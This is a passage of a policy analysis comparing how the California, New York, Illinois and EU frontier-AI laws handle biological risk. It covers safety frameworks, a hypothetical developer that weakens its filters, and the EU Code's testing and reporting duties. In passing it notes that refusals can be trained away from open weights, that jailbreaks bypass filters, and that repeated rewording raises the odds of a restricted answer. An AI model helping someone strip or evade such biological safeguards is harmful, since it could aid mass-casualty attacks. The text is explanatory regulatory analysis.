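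Distillation widens this gap. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley notes that the amended version dropped that provision. In the EU, according to Technology's Legal Edge, smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose. Their developers therefore have documentation and copyright duties, but they must assess biological risk only if the model has systemic risk. The Commission could still designate a distilled model as having systemic risk if it proved dangerous, but someone would first have to notice the danger and test for it.

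### Foreign developers and universities

Under *Article 2* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's act has no express territorial limit, but Cooley points out that the state's courts generally presume that a Californian law does not apply to conduct elsewhere. A foreign company that sells access to customers in these places is probably covered, although New York or California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

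CSET argued that European rules could improve models everywhere, because training above 10^25 operations is so expensive that developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions. The argument is more persuasive for refusal training, which is part of the model, than for filters and account checks, which a company can vary by country at little cost.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. California has no comparable exemption. This difference has little practical effect, because few universities could pay for a training run above 10^26 operations, and none of the acts covers the smaller biological models that academic groups build.

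### Cloud providers and published weights

The state laws define a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or started its training. A cloud company that only rents out access to another company's model does not meet that definition. If the cloud company also trains frontier models, its safety framework has to cover those models but not the others it hosts.

This may not matter much for a model that only its developer controls, because the developer can impose conditions on the host. It matters more for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host of such a model can filter requests and check accounts, and may be the only company able to do so, but none of these laws requires it to.

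None of the laws bans publishing model weights. Under the state laws, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model must publish the same reports as any other frontier developer. The required safety framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", but the developer remains free to release them. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce biological risk just as companies that keep their weights private must. They cannot honestly rely on filters that are not part of the download, or on refusals that users can train away.

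The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, releases its Kimi models with open weights. If training one took more than 10^25 operations, Moonshot must meet the EU's full duties when it offers that model there, whatever its revenue. The state laws would apply only above 10^26 operations, and Moonshot would need a safety framework only if its group had also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach the EU limit at about 56 billion active parameters and the states' limit at about 556 billion, so a very capable open model can easily fall between the two.

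Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May explain in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 8 × 10^24, and someone who downloads the weights and trains away the refusals would use a minute fraction of that. The state definitions are less clear about modified models, but the most natural reading is that they cover only someone who has personally used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations.

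The modified copy could then run on a rented server with no biological filters and no checks on its users, and neither the person who changed it nor the company hosting it would break any of these laws.

### Computing power or biological ability

California's legislature chose narrow coverage because it wanted to monitor the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An analysis for the State Assembly called the bill's approach very light-touch. Narrow coverage is also practical, because serious biological testing takes scarce specialists, whom the largest companies can afford. It also focuses on general-purpose models, which are the ones that might help people with little training because they explain things in ordinary language and have very large numbers of users.

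Computing power is convenient as a legal test because a company knows before it starts training whether the law will apply. A test based on a model's biological ability is harder to use because somebody has to measure that ability first, and measuring it is much of what the law is supposed to require. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommended that governments be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The legislature has acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

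The opposing argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do in biology, and that computing and revenue are poor substitutes for measuring this. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. They also cite a survey that counted 1,107 biological tools in 76 countries and found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it. Developers evidently did not routinely restrict access to the more dangerous tools, so voluntary caution does not compensate for the gap in the law.

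The urgency of that gap depends on what the tools can do now. Researchers have used the Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works in the laboratory. Most of the 1,107 tools probably pose little danger, and a law covering them all would burden much ordinary science.

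A separate computing threshold for biological models, as in the 2023 order, would be a reasonable compromise. It would cover the largest design models and spare most academic work, but it would miss small specialised tools. Lawmakers would also need to write different duties for biological models. Chan and colleagues argue that the safety training developers use for general-purpose models transfers poorly to biological ones, and a model that outputs DNA can't give users a reason for a refusal. As with open-weight models, most of the available controls are choices the developer makes before release.

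The revenue limit is harder to defend on grounds of biological risk. It measures what a company can afford, which justifies asking less paperwork of a small developer but is a weak reason to excuse that developer from publishing biological test results for a model as powerful as those of the largest companies.

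## The state laws' duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

California, New York and Illinois let a large frontier developer choose its own biological safeguards, but the developer must describe them in a published safety framework and follow that framework.

California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill to regulate frontier models, in 2024. That year he also convened the working group that wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for a State Assembly committee, describes SB 53 as a much narrower bill intended to put the group's recommendations into law.

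### The risks a framework has to address

Under the acts' shared definition of "catastrophic risk", a framework must address single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A biological incident counts only if the model contributes "expert-level assistance".

Because property damage counts, an attack on crops or livestock could qualify even if it hurt nobody. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The harm must come from a single incident, so if a model helped ten people carry out unconnected attacks with ten victims each, none of the attacks would reach the threshold, despite a total of 100 victims.

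None of the acts defines "expert-level". The phrase describes the quality of the help, not the skill of the person receiving it, so help to a novice can qualify. On a broad reading, it covers any advice an expert would give, including corrections to a student's laboratory technique. On a narrow reading, the advice must contain something only an expert would know. The narrow reading would exclude help with much of what held back the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, who struggled with ordinary tasks such as assembling DNA. Each developer picks its own reading when it sets its capability thresholds, because the acts require it only to describe how it defines those thresholds.

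### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must first write a framework covering ten topics, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. The most important for biology are:

- the capability thresholds and how the developer tests for them
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
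- its use of outside assessors
- its security for unreleased model weights.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors can comply by describing that approach. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a document with no safeguards would probably not qualify. However, the act does not state how well the safeguards must work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for developers and regulators, concludes that both SB 53 and New York's act set "no minimum standard" for the plan.

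The developer then publishes the framework on its website. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Some biological redactions are sensible, since a full description of what a filter looks for would help people evade it. A developer could also use the same exceptions to withhold details that would reveal weak evidence.

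Once a developer publishes its framework, it must "implement" and "comply with" it. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act sets no test for the justification, so saving money, satisfying customers and responding to new evidence are all permissible reasons.

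Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and its other steps to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to change. A developer that had no outside evaluation of biological risk can comply by saying so.

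This report may contain little about trusted access and filters, two important controls on biological use. Conditions that apply only to vetted scientists are probably not "generally applicable", so a developer may not have to explain how it decides who gets trusted access. A change to a filter may not count as a modification of the model, so it may not require a new report. For example, the classifier Anthropic introduced in August 2026 greatly changed which biology questions Fable 5 would answer, but it worked outside the model. Each developer's framework describes how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

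The act also covers risks that arise before release, when only the developer's staff can use a model. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that employees may work with helpful-only versions, which would give a malicious insider much more help. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential, and Delaney and colleagues found that developers have considerable discretion over what to include.

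No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules apply to any statement, including one in an interview or an advertisement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a company may not claim to be using a biological filter that it knows it has switched off.

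### Where New York and Illinois differ

The other two acts have the same ten topics, yearly review and 30-day rule. They differ mostly in how much information the developer provides and who receives it.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
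| Risk summaries for new models | No special format | No special format | Machine-readable format |
| Company statement filed with the state | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Express power to add publication rules | None | Yes, for a new state office | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

Because the New York State Senate's text includes the words "in detail", New York's attorney general could argue that a framework promising only "appropriate biological safeguards" does not comply. That argument would be harder to make in California. However, a developer can describe a filter in detail even if the filter is weak.

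New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may also consider further reporting or publication rules. It could perhaps make developers publish how much of their traffic passes through a biological filter, a figure the framework duty does not specifically require. This power concerns information, so it is not clear that the office could use it to demand a better filter. The statements that developers file in New York and Illinois mainly identify the company, its owners and its contacts.

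Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries is meant to help others verify what developers say about their models. The summaries would make results easier to compare across companies, if the companies had run comparable tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three acts together amount to a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

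### The safeguard duty New York removed

The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was considerably stricter. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It could not deploy the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk. The developer's written plan had to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

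"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The casualty threshold was higher than California's, but the biological part of the definition was broader in other ways. It covered the creation or use of a weapon that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled", and it neither required expert-level assistance nor excluded publicly available information. When another person inflicted the harm, the act held the developer responsible only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it.

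When Hochul signed the act, she and the legislature had already agreed to rewrite it. To get the bill through, lawmakers reportedly accepted changes she had requested, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Commentary from early 2026 can therefore describe either the signed text or the agreed rewrite. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for instance, analysed the agreed changes before the legislature had passed them. The March 2026 amendment removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on deployment that posed an unreasonable risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that California's wording replaced much of the text, although several of New York's own provisions survived.

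Hochul's public reason was consistency between states. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she said building on California's law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Critics had also objected to the original standard. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the standard gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable.

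The desire for consistency explains why New York wanted a common text, but not why it had to be the weaker one. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right that developers will treat these laws as a national standard, a strict rule in New York might have raised safeguards across the country. The objection about discretion is stronger. Experts struggle to agree on whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and a developer could reasonably worry about a court deciding the question after an attack. But courts judge whether companies in many other technical fields took reasonable care.

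### A developer that weakens its filter

Alder, a hypothetical large frontier developer, publishes a framework in January 2027 promising that any model that reaches the framework's biological threshold will have a filter on every request and answer. It releases such a model in March. Business customers complain that the filter blocks legitimate research, and Alder begins to go back on its promise.

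| 2027 | What Alder does | Does it violate the California and New York acts? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Quietly switches off the filter for business customers | Yes. It is no longer complying with its framework. |
| June | Tells the public that the filter still covers everyone | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. |
| July | Rewrites the framework to rely on refusal training, with filters "where Alder considers them appropriate", and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Probably not in California. In New York, the attorney general could object that the new wording lacks detail. |
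| August | Decides that filters are not appropriate and switches them off for everyone | No, if the new framework is valid. |

Alder violates the law in May even if nobody misuses the model. Its July rewrite does not excuse that violation, and it could still face a civil penalty. By August, Alder is probably acting lawfully, even though its users have less protection than they had in May. If New York objected to the vague wording, Alder could fix it by stating exactly when it would leave the filters off.

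Alder would not have broken its promise if it had rewritten its framework in April and then switched off the filter in May. A well-advised company will therefore revise its framework before it weakens a safeguard. The law still requires the company to announce the change, which gives customers, journalists and legislators a chance to object. That may deter a company that cares about its reputation.

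The 30-day rule weakens this warning. The acts do not make clear which version binds a developer that has changed its framework but not yet published the new one. Alder could argue that it was following its current framework, even though only the old one was public. An attorney general could answer that a developer must comply with the framework it has published.

Alder's explanation must also be truthful. If it wrote that tests showed the filter was unnecessary when they showed the opposite, it would probably be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An honest statement that the filter cost too much would be lawful. When Alder releases its next model, it must summarise its biological assessments and their results, so outsiders might learn that it had found a dangerous capability and still chosen not to filter requests.

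New York's original act would have treated August differently. The attorney general could have argued that Alder had failed to implement appropriate safeguards, regardless of the commitments in its framework, and asked a court to order a change. The state would have had to prove that the remaining risk was unreasonable, which would have been difficult if Alder could show that its refusal training worked well. Under the present acts, whether the remaining risk was unreasonable is not at issue. All three leave duties under other laws in place, though, so following a weak framework would not automatically protect Alder if a victim sued it for negligence.

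### How specific a real framework is

The duty to comply is only as strict as the promises a company makes. xAI's framework of August 2025, published before SB 53 took effect, makes an unusually measurable promise to limit the share of restricted requests its model answers to one in twenty. An outsider with access to the model could test whether it meets this limit, and a clear failure would be easy to describe to a court.

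The number is less exact than it looks because the result depends on which requests count as restricted and how hard the testers try to disguise them. It is also a modest target. Suppose a model just missed it by answering exactly 5% of restricted requests, and each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may lead the company to close the account. Even so, a company could keep its promise with a rate just under 5% while a persistent user still got some dangerous answers.

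Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, by contrast, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. That test is closer to what matters, but much harder to enforce. When Anthropic is unsure whether a model meets it, a state would have trouble proving that the company judged wrongly. The vagueness has done little harm so far, because Anthropic has erred on the side of caution.

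Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague because the law penalizes them for breaking their own commitments. A company that promises to filter all traffic and test the filter every month can violate the law in several ways, while one that promises "proportionate safeguards" has hardly any way to violate it. New York's requirement for detail is the only part of the framework duty that directly counters this incentive.

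### The argument over self-written plans

The main argument for letting developers write their own plans is that they know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what the companies report. It traces this approach to the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues. The two reports share some authors, so the newer one is better read as developing the argument than as independent support for it.

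The second argument is that the technology changes quickly. Singer and colleagues warn that acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Publishing plans and test results gives legislators better evidence for later rules. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

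Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biological filter within two months of launch. If a statute had required the original filter, it would have continued to block harmless questions from patients and students until the legislature changed the law.

Disclosure can also influence companies without court enforcement. Brookings suggested that customers, investors and acquirers may come to expect the reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. Start-ups too small for the heavier duties might then adopt these practices voluntarily. More companies would write safety plans, though the plans would not necessarily be good.

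The objection is that a developer can comply with the law by writing a weak plan and following it. California's legislature was aware of this limitation. It stated in SB 53 that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The act contains no general duty to take that care.

Developers' expertise is a reason to let them control the technical design. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would suffer from a biological attack have no part in the decision and the developer profits from releasing the model. The argument that technology changes quickly is strongest against rules that prescribe a particular filter. New York's original duty prescribed none, so a developer could have met it with whatever methods worked best at the time. Such a general duty, alongside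 the published framework, would have kept most of the flexibility that supporters of self-written plans value. However, companies would have been less certain about what the law required, and regulators would have needed enough biological expertise to challenge a company's judgement.

Published frameworks have become the usual model for American legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around them, with examples including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Singer and colleagues support the approach but argue that lawmakers should not stop at SB 53.

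California may be the first of the three states to go further. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting proposal of 18 November included baseline safety standards for developers and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported in early December that Newsom also planned an order to help agencies implement new rules faster once they became law. Until the legislature acts, a developer in California can still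 choose how strong its biological filters will be.

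## The EU duty to assess biological risk and reduce it to an acceptable level

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever the company's own plan contains. The Act leaves most of the detail to the EU Code, which also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but lets each developer propose what "acceptable" means.

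### What binds developers and what is voluntary

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the Act. Its current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
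- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not mention biology, filters or vetted users, and it does not state how far a developer must reduce a risk. The EU Code covers these points for the companies that sign it.

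Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not a guarantee. The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had fallen short. A signatory that departs from one of the Code's measures does not automatically violate the Act either, because only Article 55 is binding. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would offer more protection, because a company that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covered. Once such a standard exists, it will replace the Code as the way to show compliance.

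A company that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not define that phrase. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the Code informs how the Commission judges these alternatives. A company that refuses to sign the Code may therefore still have to explain why its method is as good as the Code's.

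The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus, simplified parts of the AI Act but did not amend Article 55, so these duties remain in place. The delays it introduced, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to "high-risk AI systems", a separate category with its own rules. It changes only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, so that the Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The lawmakers explained that approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, but the same explanation indicates that developers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

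### From a biological scenario to a risk estimate

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process for handling biological risk. Independent experts led the drafting for the Commission. Signatories must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk for every model with systemic risk, even if they believe the model is poor at biology. The Code describes this as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people and significantly increasing the harm they could do.

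This description is broader than the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum number of victims, does not require expert-level help and does not exclude publicly available information. Because it includes accidents, a developer should also consider the risk that a legitimate laboratory follows a model's bad advice about handling a pathogen. The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement, but a model that only repeated information found through a search engine would probably not lower the barriers enough to count.

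The developer next writes risk scenarios, which describe how the harm might happen. For example, a biology graduate might get past the model's refusals and spend several months using it to plan work on a known pathogen, or a scientist at an approved laboratory might misuse trusted access. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but leaves their number and detail to the developer.

The choice of scenarios affects how rigorously a developer must test its model, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in those scenarios. A developer that considers only novice attackers can justify less demanding tests than one that also considers a team able to retrain the model or connect it to biological design tools. The Code limits this freedom by requiring state-of-the-art testing methods in every case.

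Testers must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and must do some open-ended testing as well as any fixed tests. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It lists question sets, red teaming and studies of human uplift as example methods, so a developer does not have to run a laboratory trial.

The results must also be valid and reproducible. The Code suggests showing this with evidence such as large enough samples and adequate statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Much of the existing biological evidence is weak by this standard, including the 2025 laboratory trial and Anthropic's expert ratings of Mythos 5.1. A developer could argue that nobody has better evidence, but it would then have to allow for the uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

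Finally, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may give a range of probabilities or call the risk "moderate".

### The developer's own limit

For CBRN risk, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. In its framework, the signatory must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far.

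The developer must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Code sets no limit on the probability of an attack, the number of expected deaths or a model's test score. Two companies could therefore set different limits for equally capable models, and each could comply if its justification was sound.

The developer must add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 60% on a virology test, and its past tests have scored models up to 10 percentage points below what skilled users could achieve with them. With a 10-point margin, it would treat any model scoring 50% or more as having reached the tier. A model that scored 53% would therefore need the stronger safeguards, but with a 5-point margin it would not. The Code requires a margin "appropriate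 for the systemic risk" but does not fix its size. Anthropic's precautionary approach to CB-1 works much like a wide margin.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from sale. This commitment also covers models used only by the company's own staff. It resembles the ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk that New York removed from its act. The main difference is that under the EU commitment, the developer makes the first judgement using criteria it wrote.

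### Safeguards and access for vetted users

The Code does not require developers to limit sensitive biology to vetted users. It gives eight examples of safeguards, including filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and releasing a model in stages. It mentions "limiting API access to vetted users" as one way to stage a release (an API is a connection through which other software uses a model). Signatories may choose any of these safeguards, combine them or use something else.

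A developer must make its safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how it releases the model. The Code's two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, which means tricking the model into bypassing its safeguards, and fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's refusals. A developer that publishes its weights would find this requirement especially hard to meet with refusal training. A developer that hosts its own model can prevent most users from fine-tuning it, but still has to test it against jailbreaking.

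In the Code's example of vetted access, a developer starts with a small group of vetted users and expands access as it learns more. Some trusted-access schemes now in use work differently. Anthropic's scheme for life scientists loosens the safeguards for vetted users, which creates a version of the model that could be more dangerous in the wrong hands. The Code's definition of a model includes its different versions, and the developer must report how their safeguards and risks differ. Signatories do not have to offer trusted access, but those that do must therefore include it in the risk assessment.

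One of the Code's opening principles encourages targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". However, none of the measures specifically requires developers to count how many legitimate biology requests they block, so a signatory could demonstrate strong protection while knowing little about how much its filters hinder researchers.

### Security of the model weights

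The Code is more specific about theft. Signatories must protect their model weights against insiders and against an outside attacker roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and extensive attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. They must also consider other attackers they expect. The minimum does not expressly include a state intelligence service, which could have far more money and time.

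An appendix lists security objectives and the measures that should achieve them. Developers should keep a register of every device that stores the model weights, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of staff who could gain access to them. They should also limit how quickly data can leave the systems that use the weights. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

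These security commitments end when the developer publishes the weights. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption does not mention particular abilities, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker overall than a downloadable model but better at virology.

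### The Model Report

A signatory must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. The signatory does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model.

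For biological risk, the report must contain:

- the reasons why the developer considers the risk acceptable, with its safety margin
- the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
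- the safeguards, how they meet the requirement for robustness, and their limitations.

The samples could help an official judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. The stated conditions also matter after release. A developer that wrote that the risk was acceptable because no public jailbreak worked on biological questions would have to update the report if someone discovered one.

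The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. A signatory must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. Compared with California's act, the EU Code gives a regulator more of the evidence but guarantees the public less information.

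| Part of the process | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | CBRN risk is always included | Which biological scenarios to study |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods and access to the least restricted version | Which tests to run and what to compare the results with |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
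| Safeguards | They must be robust against attempts to bypass them | Whether to use filters, refusals, vetted access or other methods |
| Weight security | A minimum attacker and a list of security objectives | Which other attackers to expect |
| Reporting | A detailed report to the AI Office, with updates | How to express the risk estimate |

The fixed requirements can become stricter without a change in the text. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond best practice. As researchers improve biological tests, a company that keeps using its old ones may stop complying. Tying the requirements to current methods works less well where nobody has a good method. For example, the best available way to predict whether a novice could complete the laboratory work may still be poor.

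### Alder's filters under the EU rules

Alder, the hypothetical developer that promised biological filters and then removed them, would have a harder time in Europe. Suppose it has signed the Code and sells its model there. The model has reached Alder's biological tier, and in its Model Report, Alder gives the filters as a main reason the risk is acceptable.

In May, Alder quietly switches off the filter for business customers without completing a full new risk assessment or updating its report. Under the state laws, a change to a filter may not count as a change to the model. The Code is clearer, because its definition of a model includes versions with different safeguards. If a developer deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, it must complete a full new assessment and update its report before customers get the changed version.

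In June, Alder tells the public that the filter still covers everyone. The Code has no equivalent of the state laws' rule against misleading public statements.

In July, Alder rewrites its framework to rely on refusal training, with filters "where Alder considers them appropriate". Alder must record how and why it changed the framework and send the AI Office the full new version within five business days of approving it internally. The wording about filters is a problem because it is vague, and the framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires. Even a clearer version would not settle whether Alder could remove the filters.

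In August, Alder switches off the filters for everyone. The state laws probably allow this. Under the Code, Alder must first show that refusal training alone keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and is robust against jailbreaks. If skilled testers regularly get dangerous biological answers from the unfiltered model, Alder will struggle to show this. It would then have to restore the filters, find another safeguard that works, restrict the model or withdraw it. The cost of the filters may justify a new framework in California, but it does not make the biological risk acceptable under the Code.

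Alder's customers say the filter blocks real research, which is a legitimate complaint. Alder could build a narrower filter. If tests showed that the new filter stopped dangerous requests just as well, Alder's original reasons would still hold and the company might not need a full reassessment. If the tests were less clear, the reassessment could take weeks, and legitimate researchers would have to wait.

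Alder might instead raise the threshold for its biological tier and argue that the model no longer reaches it. The AI Office would see the change and Alder's reasons for it, and could compare them with the test results. But the Code gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so officials would need enough expertise to challenge Alder on the biology.

Alder could also keep the filters only for European customers and argue that it had reduced the risk from the version it sells in the EU. The Commission could answer that a contagious pathogen made elsewhere could still reach Europe, and that Article 55 covers risks at EU level from the use of the model. The article does not clearly settle this disagreement.

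If Alder had not signed the Code, the Code's detailed deadlines and reporting measures would not apply. Alder would still have to assess and mitigate the risk and show the Commission that its method was adequate. Its August decision would therefore remain open to challenge, but both sides would have less guidance about what Alder needed to prove.

### GovAI's proposals for biological risk

GovAI's October report argues that the current rules give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It identifies three problems for the AI Office and makes nine recommendations, five of which it treats as priorities.

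Officials cannot easily compare results from different companies because developers use different tests, baselines and reporting formats. For example, OpenAI's framework used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while the 2025 laboratory trial used the internet of 2025. A claim of "moderate uplift" could mean quite different things against these two baselines.

The AI Office has begun to develop its own tests. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. Running the same tests on several models would make the models easier to compare. GovAI also belongs to the consortium, so it has a stake in this work.

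GovAI also found that developers have mostly evaluated the public versions of their models and paid less consistent attention to trusted access. A test of the public version may reveal little about the version that vetted scientists use. The likely attacker is also different, because an approved biologist may already have a laboratory and the skill to notice the model's mistakes. A useful assessment would have trained biologists test the less restricted version and would check whether somebody with false credentials could get approval.

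The AI Office still has limited information about how developers monitor biological risks and respond to what they find, both before and after release. A report written before release can describe an excellent filter that later stops covering some users. A regulator would need information about how the safeguards were working in practice to notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor conversations.

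GovAI says its recommendations show developers how to meet requirements that the Code states in general terms, though some of them also depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The Code's wording suggests where new guidance or revision would be needed to make each priority a requirement for all signatories.

| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires | Further action needed for a common requirement |
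|---|---|---|
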